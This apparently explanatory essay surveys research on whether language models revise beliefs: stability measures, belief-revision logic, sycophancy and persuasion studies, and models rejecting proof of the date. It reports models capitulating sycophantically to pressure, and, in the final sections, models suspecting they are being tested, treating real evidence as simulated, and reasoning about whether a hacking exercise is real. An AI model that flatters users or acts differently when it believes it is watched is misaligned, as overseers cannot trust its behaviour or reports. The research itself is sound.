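A second statistic, excess movement, compares how much beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, movement is usually the squared change in probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). The Bayesian who went from 80% to either 90% or 50% had an expected movement of 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03. Uncertainty also fell by 0.03, from 0.16 to an average of 0.13. A belief that swings back and forth without settling moves more than its uncertainty falls, as the beliefs in Akke and colleagues' experiments did. A frozen belief doesn't move and its uncertainty doesn't fall, so its excess is again zero.

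Anyone using either statistic to look for unrevisable beliefs therefore also needs to check whether the belief can change at all. They could show the model evidence that any sensible reader would find strong, without having to know exactly how strong it is.

### Whether a belief survives alongside others

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) look at how a belief fits with everything else the model accepts. A model might assign the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris, even though the two probabilities are equal.

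Their measure builds on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a belief should stay probable when combined with anything the believer doesn't reject. Graded belief stability is the share of such statements under which a belief P survives:

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x stands for each statement in the test, other than P, that the model believes or suspends judgment on. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If Pr(P | x) stays above t for 88 out of 100 such statements, the stability of P is 0.88.

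To find these probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to sort a model's activations for each statement into true, false or neither. The "neither" statements are about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classes as beliefs. They then use another probe on the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P". Because there are three categories, t can be little more than a third, so a belief can count as surviving even when "true" is no longer the most likely category.

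The study covered 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

| Subject | Typical stability (median of the models' averages) | Variation in stability explained by belief probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 46% |
| Uses of medicines | 0.71 | 39% |
| Word definitions | 0.74 | 47% |

The probability a model assigned to each belief therefore explained less than half of the variation in stability. Some of the rest may be measurement noise, but the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability across models. The correlation was positive in 99% of model pairs, though modest, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31. Dies and colleagues note that features of the sentences or the probes could also produce this similarity.

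To test whether stability predicts behavior, they then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times on each with questions such as "Are you sure about that?" The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. Movement also included increases in confidence, so the result doesn't show that the model gave up less stable beliefs more often.

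The main limitation for detecting unrevisable beliefs is the choice of x. The measure uses only statements the model doesn't reject, but models often reject the strongest evidence against their firm beliefs. If a model is sure that Oslo isn't in Sweden, the measure excludes "Oslo is in Sweden". A dogmatic model that rejected everything in conflict with its beliefs could score close to 1, and so could a well-informed one. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable but not reliable.

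A low score is also ambiguous. Most pairs of statements in such a test are unrelated. For example, learning where Surat is should not affect a belief about Oslo. If it does, the model or the probe may be sensitive to irrelevant text. A better test for unrevisable beliefs would use the same "Given x, P" sentences, but choose an x that would be strong evidence against P if it were true.

### The logic of belief revision

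AGM theory, the classical logic of belief revision, doesn't use probabilities. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory represents what someone believes as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. Contraction removes a sentence from the set without adding its opposite. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it.

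The theory sets conditions, called postulates, that rational changes should meet. The Success postulate for revision requires the new sentence to be in the revised set. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, makes an exception for a new sentence that leads to a contradiction. The Success postulate for contraction requires the unwanted sentence to be gone, unless it is a logical truth. The Consistency postulate rules out a contradiction in the revised set unless the new sentence is itself contradictory.

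An effectively unrevisable belief breaks these rules. Suppose a system believes that a valve is closed and receives the sentence "the valve is open". Success requires it to accept the new sentence, and Consistency then requires it to give up the old belief. If it still believes the valve is closed, it has either rejected the new sentence, which violates Success, or accepted a contradiction, which violates Consistency. If someone asks it only to stop believing that the valve is closed and it can't, it violates Success for contraction.

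Revising beliefs often means choosing which one to give up. Suppose someone believes that all metals expand when heated and that a certain bar is metal, then sees that the bar doesn't expand when heated. They could drop the law or the belief that the bar is metal. Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed settling such choices by epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are for explanation and inquiry. Laws of nature usually rank above single facts, so the person should drop the belief about the bar. The Martingale Score measures a different kind of entrenchment, a bias in how beliefs change.

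Even a highly entrenched belief can be given up in this theory. When someone removes a belief p, another belief q stays only if p is less entrenched than "p or q", or if p is a logical truth. The same condition applies to p itself, with p in place of q. Since "p or p" just means p, and nothing is less entrenched than itself, p has to go unless it is a logical truth. High entrenchment therefore protects a belief only when people could give up something else instead. A further postulate, Maximality, reserves the top rank for logical truths.

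The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that real people have beliefs that nothing will make them give up, and logicians have built formal models of such beliefs. In Makinson's screened revision, a set of core beliefs is immune, and the system rejects any new sentence that conflicts with them. In shielded contraction, some sentences can't be removed even though they aren't logical truths. Both models describe beliefs that nothing at all can change, which is a stricter condition than outlasting any realistic evidence.

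Success is the most disputed of the revision postulates. A chatbot that refuses to believe a user's false claim violates it, and is right to do so. AGM theory doesn't measure the strength of the evidence for a new sentence, so a violation indicates a problem only if the system should have accepted the sentence. A yes-or-no test also misses partial progress. In some extensions of the theory, new information can make a rejected sentence more plausible without making it believed, so that the sentence is easier to accept later.

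### Testing models against the logic

In a logic puzzle, the tester can stipulate that the new information is true, so there is no doubt that the model should accept it. *AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, uses 2,400 artificial scenarios to test seven models against six of the postulates and a set of rules for repeated revision. All seven satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, but they often changed more than the new information required and gave up unrelated beliefs.

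Repeated revision was harder. The models kept using retracted information (the benchmark's term is "belief inertia") and also dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than standard chat models but got worse faster as the revisions accumulated. This inertia might come from a belief that resists change, but a model that had lost track of a long list of updates would show it too. The high Success rates are weak evidence that beliefs learned in training can be revised, because the models had not already believed the invented premises.

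*DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models reasoning about rules with exceptions handle new information worse when it conflicts with their earlier conclusion. It found a statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. With extended thinking on, Qwen3-32B showed almost no bias on one type, but in the study by He and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning usually came with entrenchment. The results may differ because models can check their reasoning on puzzles with a definite answer in a way they can't for open-ended opinions.

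Models can also be too quick to give up a belief. *DeltaLogic* (2026) changes one premise of a logic problem and separates inertia, where a model keeps an outdated answer, from over-flipping, where it changes its answer after an irrelevant edit. It finds that small models of similar size can fail in different ways, and that a model that does well on the original problems may still be bad at revising its answers.

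Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, show how a one-sided test would miss this. They told ten open models to choose the candidate that had priority or, if none did, the one with the highest score. After the models chose B, the tester withdrew the statement that gave it priority. If another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched 93.1% of the time. But if B had the highest score, they correctly stayed with B only 46.7% of the time.

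Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5%. Across this task and three others, telling a smaller group of models to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 percentage points when the answer should have stayed the same. A tester who tried only cases where the answer should change would have concluded that these models revise their beliefs very well, when they often just dropped any answer whose support someone had questioned.

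## Do models resist correction in conversation, or give way too easily?

A persistent user can get language models to give up almost any stated belief, including that 2+2=4, often without offering evidence. Models hold firm more often when the user's claim is clearly false, and newer models tend to hold out longer. But neither outcome alone shows how revisable a belief is, because a model that gives way may only be telling the user what they want to hear, and one that holds firm may be ignoring good evidence along with bad.

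### Pressure and evidence

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to shift towards what a user seems to want. In its example, a user who explains how the body absorbs a drug gives the model evidence, while a user who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" only applies pressure. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user stating a belief. A model that would have given the same answer anyway is not being sycophantic, so a tester has to ask each question both with and without the user's opinion.

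Mohsin and colleagues set two conditions for a sound model. Pressure should not change its answer when the evidence stays the same, and opposite evidence should lead to different answers however much pressure the user applies. A model that ignored everything users told it would meet the first condition but fail the second.

Suppose three models each start with 90% credence in a claim. A tester applies pressure against the claim, presents evidence against it with a Bayes factor of 100, or does both.

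| Model responds to | Pressure only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 90% | 8% | 8% |
| Pressure | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Neither | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A tester who always did both could hardly tell the first model from the second. A tester who only applied pressure couldn't tell the first from the third, which has the unrevisable belief. Most persuasion experiments fill in only one of these columns.

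### Dialogues about core beliefs

Sokol and colleagues pressured models to change their beliefs without offering evidence. They were looking for core beliefs, which people tend to keep even when they can't answer an argument against them. They chose five candidates: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2+2=4. In each dialogue, the user stated the opposite and then worked through a series of challenges, such as arguing that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, appealing to friendship and trust, exploiting the model's earlier concessions, or attacking its style of arguing. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment, but not if it only admitted to some uncertainty.

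Appeals to trust were enough to make all eight models in the first round, in October 2025, give way, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected those appeals but gave way later, after the user had drawn them into general skepticism about their training and then criticized how they were defending themselves.

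An earlier version of the study reported that three of the newer models resisted in all five domains. GPT-5.2 did not give way in any of 65 turns, while the smaller GPT-5 mini gave up all five beliefs. But when Sokol and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality through its standing instructions, it eventually withdrew its belief in the Moon landings and offered a credence of 50%. They concluded that its resistance had been a trained manner of arguing, since an instruction about tone could remove it. That inference looks weaker now that the later version reports a way to break every model. The friendly personality may only have made GPT-5.2 give way sooner.

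A model that started out 99.99% confident that the Moon landings happened would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10,000 to justify falling to 50%. The argument that a language model knows only what its training text contains does not provide such evidence, because it applies equally to every fact the model has learned, and the model could have taken it into account before the conversation began.

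We can't tell from these dialogues how easily an ordinary user would shift these beliefs, because a single failure in five runs counted and the study doesn't report how often models gave way. No one put people through the same script either, and some of them would probably also say odd things after twenty rounds.

### Persuasion by false messages

Small models can abandon a correct answer after one message arguing against it. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. They then sent each model up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, they asked the question again separately, read the answer from the token probabilities, and left this check out of the conversation. A model that said "good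 point" but kept its answer would therefore not count as persuaded.

Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, switched from the right answer to the wrong one on about 96% of the questions, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message. GPT-4o-mini switched on about 28%. Larger models did not always switch less. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 switched on about 68% of questions, and the 7-billion-parameter version on about 51%. Answers to medical questions were the easiest to overturn.

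Huang and colleagues also tried to make models more resistant to persuasion. Asking for a confidence score with each answer lowered resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. A plain instruction to maintain correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 60% to 95%, and further training on cases where it had failed raised it to 98.6%. The same training left Llama 3.3-70B's resistance at about 14%.

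Every message argued for a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all messages would score 100%. GPT-4o-mini may have learned to recognize bad arguments, or to ignore all arguments. A developer would need to test it on true corrections to find out which.

### Debate and reading

Beliefs can also drift during work that doesn't look like an attack. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, pairs of models debated 30 safety-related requests and 30 moral dilemmas for up to ten rounds, then answered the original questions again. GPT-5 changed sides in 54.7% of cases, and in 72.7% when the other model used relevant facts to persuade it. Claude Sonnet 4 changed sides in about a quarter of cases under either method.

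A model can change its answers without anyone arguing with it. Six models read long political texts and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Letting the models do their own web research had less effect, changing at most 10.8% of answers, perhaps because the research software gave them short excerpts and summaries rather than whole books.

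The debate figures partly reflect the choice of questions. The two models had disagreed on the safety requests from the start, and moral dilemmas seldom have an agreed answer, so a small shift could move a model near the middle to the other side. But some shifts were large. GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points on a scale from 0 to 100 after debate. Some of that movement may have been reasonable, since any relevant facts the persuader supplied were evidence.

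In the reading experiment, the general slant of the texts seems to have mattered more than their arguments on any particular survey question. The researchers took conservative and progressive texts and blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question. Even with as many as 200 sentences removed from the conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83 to 90% of its answers on ten selected topics. However, closeness in meaning is a rough guide to relevance, so some useful arguments may have remained.

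Models can judge the same claim differently depending on who makes it. *DialDefer* found that presenting a judgment as part of a conversation shifted five models' verdicts by 15.9 percentage points on average, while their accuracy changed by less than 2 points. The shift may not show up in an accuracy score at all, because a model that agrees more readily judges more true claims correctly and roughly as many more false claims incorrectly. The largest effect came from whether the models thought they were judging a human or another AI.

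### Whether models defend their surest answers

A bare objection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose users object to 30% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. An objection then has a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of the answer being wrong. A model with 90% confidence in its answer should drop to 75% and keep it, but a model with 60% confidence should drop to 33% and change its answer.

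A model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones, however often it defends its answers overall. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, calls this "belief-consistent". In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured it by telling models that their answers were incorrect and recording whether they kept them. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated a rank correlation between confidence and how often the models kept their answers, where +1 means that this rate rises with each step up in confidence.

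| Model | Average consistency |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 |

On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.17, so it was if anything slightly quicker to abandon the answers it was surer of. But the score depends heavily on how one measures confidence. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1-8B scored −0.89 with confidence taken from token probabilities. With confidence taken from how often its repeated answers agreed, it scored +0.64, which means it was slower to abandon the answers it was surer of.

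This score wouldn't detect an unrevisable belief, because it depends only on the order of the groups. A model that kept 99% of its doubtful answers and 99.9% of its confident ones could score +1 while hardly ever changing its mind. The difference between which answers a model gives up and how many it gives up also explains an apparent conflict over stated confidence. Pal and colleagues, who looked at which answers models gave up, found that asking three open models to state their confidence made them more consistent. Huang and colleagues, who looked at how many, found that it usually made models easier to persuade.

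*Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that models were less likely to go along with a wrong majority when they had been more confident in their initial answer. Such resistance is desirable only if that answer is right. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where two models debated questions about cause and effect, debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with over 90% confidence. However, the models were easier to persuade when their opponent expressed more confidence, and it is unclear whether confident opponents had better arguments or the stated confidence itself was persuasive.

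A model may be both too stubborn and too yielding, depending on when someone asks. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) traces changes of mind to the two errors in its title. Its experiments varied whether the model could see its own earlier answer, which is a useful control because a model may keep an answer merely to stay consistent with the text in its context.

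### Where models hold firm

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied the source and content of messages separately to see how models weigh them. They used 12 health claims that were clearly false, exaggerated a real effect, or were reasonable but stated too absolutely. Each of four models first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, then read a counterclaim that it had generated earlier to contradict its position. The counterclaim's source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4), and its evidence ranged from a small pilot study (level 1) to a large randomized trial at several sites (level 4).

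There were three possible outcomes. The model could move towards the counterclaim, stay where it was, or backfire by moving further away. Qi and Lerman summarize the result as "trust elasticity":

trust elasticity = points moved towards the counterclaim ÷ (source level × evidence level)

The averages below follow from their reported figures.

| Model | Clearly false claims | Exaggerated claims | Absolute claims |
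|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The models shifted little on clearly false claims and more on the others. None consistently backfired by holding a belief more strongly in response to contrary evidence, which would make the belief especially difficult to correct.

A high score isn't necessarily a good sign. A model that moves two points in response to a Reddit user with a pilot study scores 2, but it scores only 0.125 if it moves that far in response to the World Health Organization with a large trial. The average therefore depends mostly on reactions to weak messages. Reactions to the strongest messages are what reveal a belief that resists evidence, and for some combinations of model and claim, none of the 16 messages succeeded.

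That is the closest these persuasion studies come to finding a belief that evidence can't move, but it isn't very close, because each attempt was a single message and the trials were invented. A model that knows of much research against a claim may reasonably suspect that a trial that supports it is flawed or doesn't exist. It is more worrying when a model rejects sound evidence, as some models have done with proof of the current date.

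Training can make a model more resistant to pressure without making it less responsive to evidence. Mohsin and colleagues wrote pairs of contexts supporting opposite answers, combined each with three levels of pressure, and rewarded models for following the context. In Mistral-7B, on factual questions, a measure of how far pressure moved the answer fell from 0.049 to 0.032. The separation between answers to opposite contexts rose from 0.29 to 0.38, though it could still be much larger.

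The 2026 paper *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* uses puzzles in which a program can check after every turn what the model should believe. It counts three kinds of failure: changing a belief that should stay, keeping one that should change, and letting irrelevant text interfere. Ordinary models failed often, and prompts telling them to keep track of their beliefs helped only a little. Rewarding correct beliefs during training cut failures by 70.9% on average. As in *AGM-Bench*, though, the beliefs were about invented puzzles and were not learned in training.

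### Agreement without revision

A model can agree with a claim without changing its belief. Gemini 3 Pro once told Sokol and colleagues that evolution was false, and a tester who stopped there would have recorded that the model had given up its belief in evolution. But when they asked it to repeat the claim without caveats, it refused and said that its earlier answers had led it to affirm something contrary to the scientific consensus.

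A model's actions are a better check than its statements, and the two don't always match. *Accumulating Context* also gave models tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position, such as picking a vegan restaurant. After persuasion with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated positions but only 43.3% of its actions. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated positions and 40% of its actions. Statements mostly shifted in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Whether a model conceded or refused early on was therefore a poor guide to how it acted later.

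Models sometimes act against their stated beliefs even when nobody pressures them. Pal and colleagues asked models to forecast events and then bet on them, and no model chose the side it considered more favorable in more than 79% of cases. Smolin and Wilder found that newer, stronger models' bets matched their statements much better, so this mismatch may be shrinking.

Models sometimes assent to a claim only because they were asked to. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models will try to prove false theorems. A model that tries might sincerely believe the theorem, so the researchers also asked Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite statements. It tried in 97.7% of cases, so it was following instructions both times.

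Activations might help detect sycophancy that is hard to identify from text, but the evidence so far is mixed. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three kinds of sycophancy that produced very similar text. A classifier that read only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the activations separated all three perfectly from the fourteenth layer on. The same concession can therefore come from different processing, although some of the separation may reflect differences between the situations. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 15.2 percentage points more accurate than a text classifier at detecting when the model gave way. The researchers suspect that the model was suppressing its representation of the correct answer, which would mean it still had one. They found no such advantage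 in another model, Falcon, and suggest that its sycophancy may be mostly a matter of wording.

### No firm beliefs, or only surface tests?

Sokol and colleagues interpret their dialogues as evidence that none of the five beliefs was a core belief. They describe the models' behavior as "argument all the way down", meaning that models defended a claim while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they ran out. Some concessions also spread to related claims. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described horizons as boundaries and the Sun as a lamp crossing a ceiling. A stronger interpretation would be that models have no firm beliefs, only positions they hold until someone pushes hard enough.

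The main reason to doubt this is that every new conversation started with the model rejecting the falsehood again. GPT-4o's claim that the Earth is flat could equally be fiction produced on request. In one of the earlier version's examples of giving way, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed to adopt the user's perspective but described this as a commitment within the dialogue, not a claim about the world outside it. Sokol and colleagues did exclude openly hypothetical answers from their later definition, but they accept that a model could be playing along without saying so. They suggest probing whether the model's internal representation of the disputed claim changes when it gives way.

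The surface view seems to better explain the dialogues about arithmetic and the shape of the Earth. It is less convincing as a general defense, because the debates and readings in *Accumulating Context* changed what models did as well as what they said. If an AI agent is acting on a changed belief partway through a long task, it matters little that the original belief would return in a new conversation.

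A model that concedes only on the surface is more troubling for someone trying to correct it than one with no firm beliefs. A model without firm beliefs would be easy to correct, but also easy to sabotage. If a model's beliefs outlast its concessions, a developer can explain a mistake and receive an apology without changing the belief. To find out whether the correction worked, the developer would have to present the evidence without pressure, watch the model's decisions, and ask again in a new conversation. A model that abandons 2+2=4 under pressure may still hold other beliefs firmly, since some beliefs that researchers deliberately implanted by further training survive debate.

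## Why have some models rejected proof of today's date?

A model can reject sound proof of the date if it starts out nearly certain of a wrong date and all the proof comes from a source that might have forged it. More documents from that source then make little difference, but a check through a separate channel can correct the model's belief. A model's belief that someone is testing it can resist evidence for the same reason, and is harder to dispel because a tester might control every channel.

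### The Gemini 3 case

On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. Gemini, whose training text ended in 2024, insisted that it was still 2024. According to BusinessGhana, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

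Karpathy then noticed he had left the model's search tool off. Once he switched it on, Gemini looked up the headlines he had shown it, such as the delay of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and found they were real. It accepted the date and apologized for "gaslighting" him.

The belief was not effectively unrevisable, since an ordinary tool changed it. But a user without that tool might have kept supplying documents without success. This is Karpathy's own account of one conversation, so it doesn't show how often Gemini 3 behaved this way.

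Search results did not always convince the model either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 blog post, gives examples of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about current events. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had attributed the news pages to "alternate reality or satire", partly because they were dated 2026. In another answer, it classed GPT-5.2, a model already in use, as fictional. When asked about a White House broadcast, it decided that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was probably testing it. It then planned to answer as if the results were true.

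Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. A tester who saw only the answers would have concluded that it had accepted the date, though it may have believed the scenario was fictional and answered accordingly. This hardly matters for a question about a cabinet post, but it could matter a great deal if an agent that can take real actions believes the world is fictional.

These reports all concern Gemini 3. Google has since released Gemini 4, so they may not describe its current models.

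### How a possible forger limits the evidence

Suppose a model gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that the year is 2025, and a user shows it genuine news pages from that year. If each page is independent and has a Bayes factor of 10, three pages bring the model to even odds. But one person supplied all the pages and might have forged every one of them. Let f be the probability, if the year is not 2025, that the user has done so. If the user would certainly have such pages in 2025, then n pages together have this Bayes factor:

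Bayes factor = 1 / (f + (1 − f) × 0.1^n)

The term 0.1^n is the chance that n pages would all point to the wrong year without any forgery. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, but f does not change. With f at 1 in 100, the pages together can never shift the odds by more than a factor of 100.

| Pages shown | Credence if the pages are independent | Credence if one person may have forged them all |
|---|---|---|
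| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 99% | 9.1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 9.1% |

The right-hand column stops at odds of 1 to 10. If the model then gets a search tool that the user can't tamper with, and its results have a Bayes factor of 1,000, the odds rise to 100 to 1, a credence of 99%. The user's pages still contributed, because the tool alone would have brought the model only to even odds.

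The same numbers explain why the model accuses the user of forgery. Its prior probability was about 10 in 1,000 (1%) that the user was a forger and about 1 in 1,000 that the pages were real. After a hundred pages, these are the only two explanations left, so the model is now 91% sure that the user is a forger, even though every page he has shown it is genuine. Once the search tool confirms the date, that figure drops back to about 1%.

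The calculation follows Bayes' rule, so any error must come from its starting numbers. A 1% chance of forgery seems reasonable, since people do try to fool chatbots with false documents, and a model that assumed a lower chance would be easier to deceive. The prior is much harder to defend, because developers release models months after the training text ends, and people then use them for a year or more. A model whose text ends in 2024 should therefore assign a high probability to being used in 2025 or later. If it had started from even odds, the same pages would have raised its probability that the date they show is correct to 99%.

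Nobody has measured Gemini's actual prior or the probability it assigns to users deceiving it, so these figures only show that the mechanism could produce what Karpathy saw. A search tool helps because the user can't forge its results. But if the model assigns a 1 in 100 chance to the whole conversation being staged, search results included, the results leave the odds at 1 to 10. Gemini's remarks about simulated search results in February 2026 fit this pattern.

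### Trapped priors

Writers on human rationality describe a related failure called a "trapped prior", often using phobias as the example. Someone who is terrified of dogs meets a friendly one, mistakes its running over for an attack, and goes home more frightened than before. The fear distorts how the person perceives the dog, and the person then treats that perception as new evidence for the fear. Emotion can make this worse but isn't necessary. A reasoner makes the same mistake whenever it interprets evidence in the light of a conclusion and then counts that interpretation as further evidence for the conclusion.

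A trapped prior can usually be revised, but not by the evidence its holder is likely to meet, so it closely resembles an effectively unrevisable belief. Under the forgery limit, each genuine page still slightly raises the holder's credence in the truth until that credence levels off, whereas under a trapped prior each page lowers it and the false belief grows stronger. A tester can distinguish the two by supplying more of the same evidence and watching which way the credence moves.

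Gemini's "dead giveaways" look like a trapped prior. If the images were genuine, the oddities Gemini found in them also occur in genuine images. Suppose Gemini still treated each image as twice as likely to come from a forger, and started with odds of 1 to 10 that the date was real. Ten images would cut those odds by a factor of 1,024, to about 1 to 10,000. A search tool that multiplied the odds by 1,000 would only bring them back to about 1 to 10.

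Gemini accepted the date soon after Karpathy turned on the search tool, so it must either have distorted the evidence much less than this or trusted the tool much more. It may also have listed the giveaways only to justify a conclusion it had already reached, in which case they didn't affect the odds.

### Two versions of the current year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. The first was to ask, for instance by requesting a story about the current year. The second was to give the model a fragment such as "In 2019 there" and see whether it continued with a past verb, such as "was", or a present or future one, such as "is" or "will". The year implied by the model's grammar is the first for which the past tense is no longer more likely than the present or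 future.

In 13 models that had only learned to predict text, the verb test came within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. The stated year was unstable until the models were trained further on sample conversations, after which it matched the most common year in those samples.

The researchers next tried to change both years by writing "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They tested all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. In a small OLMo model that they had trained to expect such a line, the stated year matched the target 94.6% of the time, but the verb-tense year matched only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Several larger models showed a similar gap.

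| Model | Stated year matches the target | Verb-tense year matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Changing the weights did not reliably make the year a model states match the year its verb tenses imply, either. Training on conversations with every year shifted by a fixed amount moved the stated year almost exactly to the target, but the verb-tense year matched the target in only one of eight models. Targeted edits to the weights could move either year, but left the other almost unchanged.

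A developer who asked one of these models for the year would conclude that the correction had worked, even though the model's verb tenses still reflected the older date. But it is doubtful that the verb test measures a belief. A model that has read "In 2019 there was" many times may simply repeat the pattern, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether the verb-tense year affects any decision. Gemini's reasoning showed a similar problem when the prompt gave the date as February 12, 2026 and the model still treated 2026 as hypothetical. The verb-tense experiments covered only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, though, so they can't establish that Gemini's error had the same cause.

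### Knowing about a change without using it

A model may also give an outdated answer when it knows the current one. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished all 696 districts. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) questioned 67 models about the reform and found at least 20 that knew of it. They then gave those models old addresses and asked in plain words which province each address was in. Fourteen of the 20 models named only the new province on at most 11% of the questions.

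Adding a post-reform date before the question raised the share of answers naming the new province, to 100% in the best case. A date is not evidence that the reform happened, so it can't have changed the models' beliefs about the reform. It only indicated which period the question was about. The old answers were therefore a default rather than a firm belief. They may even have been reasonable, since a person who writes an address in the old style could well want the old province.

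The position of the date mattered too. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and switched reasoning off. Ten of twelve models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of the addresses. When the date was in the question itself and the models could reason first, seven of eight never gave only the old province. They designed the follow-up after seeing their main results and ran it once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The results still suggest that a tester should put the date in the question before concluding that a model resists an update.

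Models that already knew of the reform also handled conflicting documents better. When given one passage from before the reform and one from after it, small models that hadn't known of the change gave outdated answers 14 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 5% for five models that had known. Those five also differed from the small models in size or developer, which may explain some of the gap.

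### The belief of being tested

If a model suspects it is being tested, it has to consider that a tester can fake far more than a user with a folder of news pages can. The tester may have written the documents, built the tools and played the user. Suppose the model thinks a tester would reproduce a given realistic detail half the time, so that the detail has a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of the situation being real. If a tester who reproduces one detail would reproduce all of them, a hundred details together still have a Bayes factor of only 2. The model could therefore see a news report, a plea from a user or a shutdown notice as part of the test.

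A model that doubts apparent proof is sometimes right, as in an example that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recorded in simulated hacking exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) quotes two runs by Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. In one, the model found a valid security certificate for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and concluded that the site had to be real because no exercise could possess such a certificate. In the other, it listed the certificate among the things the exercise had faked. The second conclusion was correct, because another AI model was inventing the results of every check.

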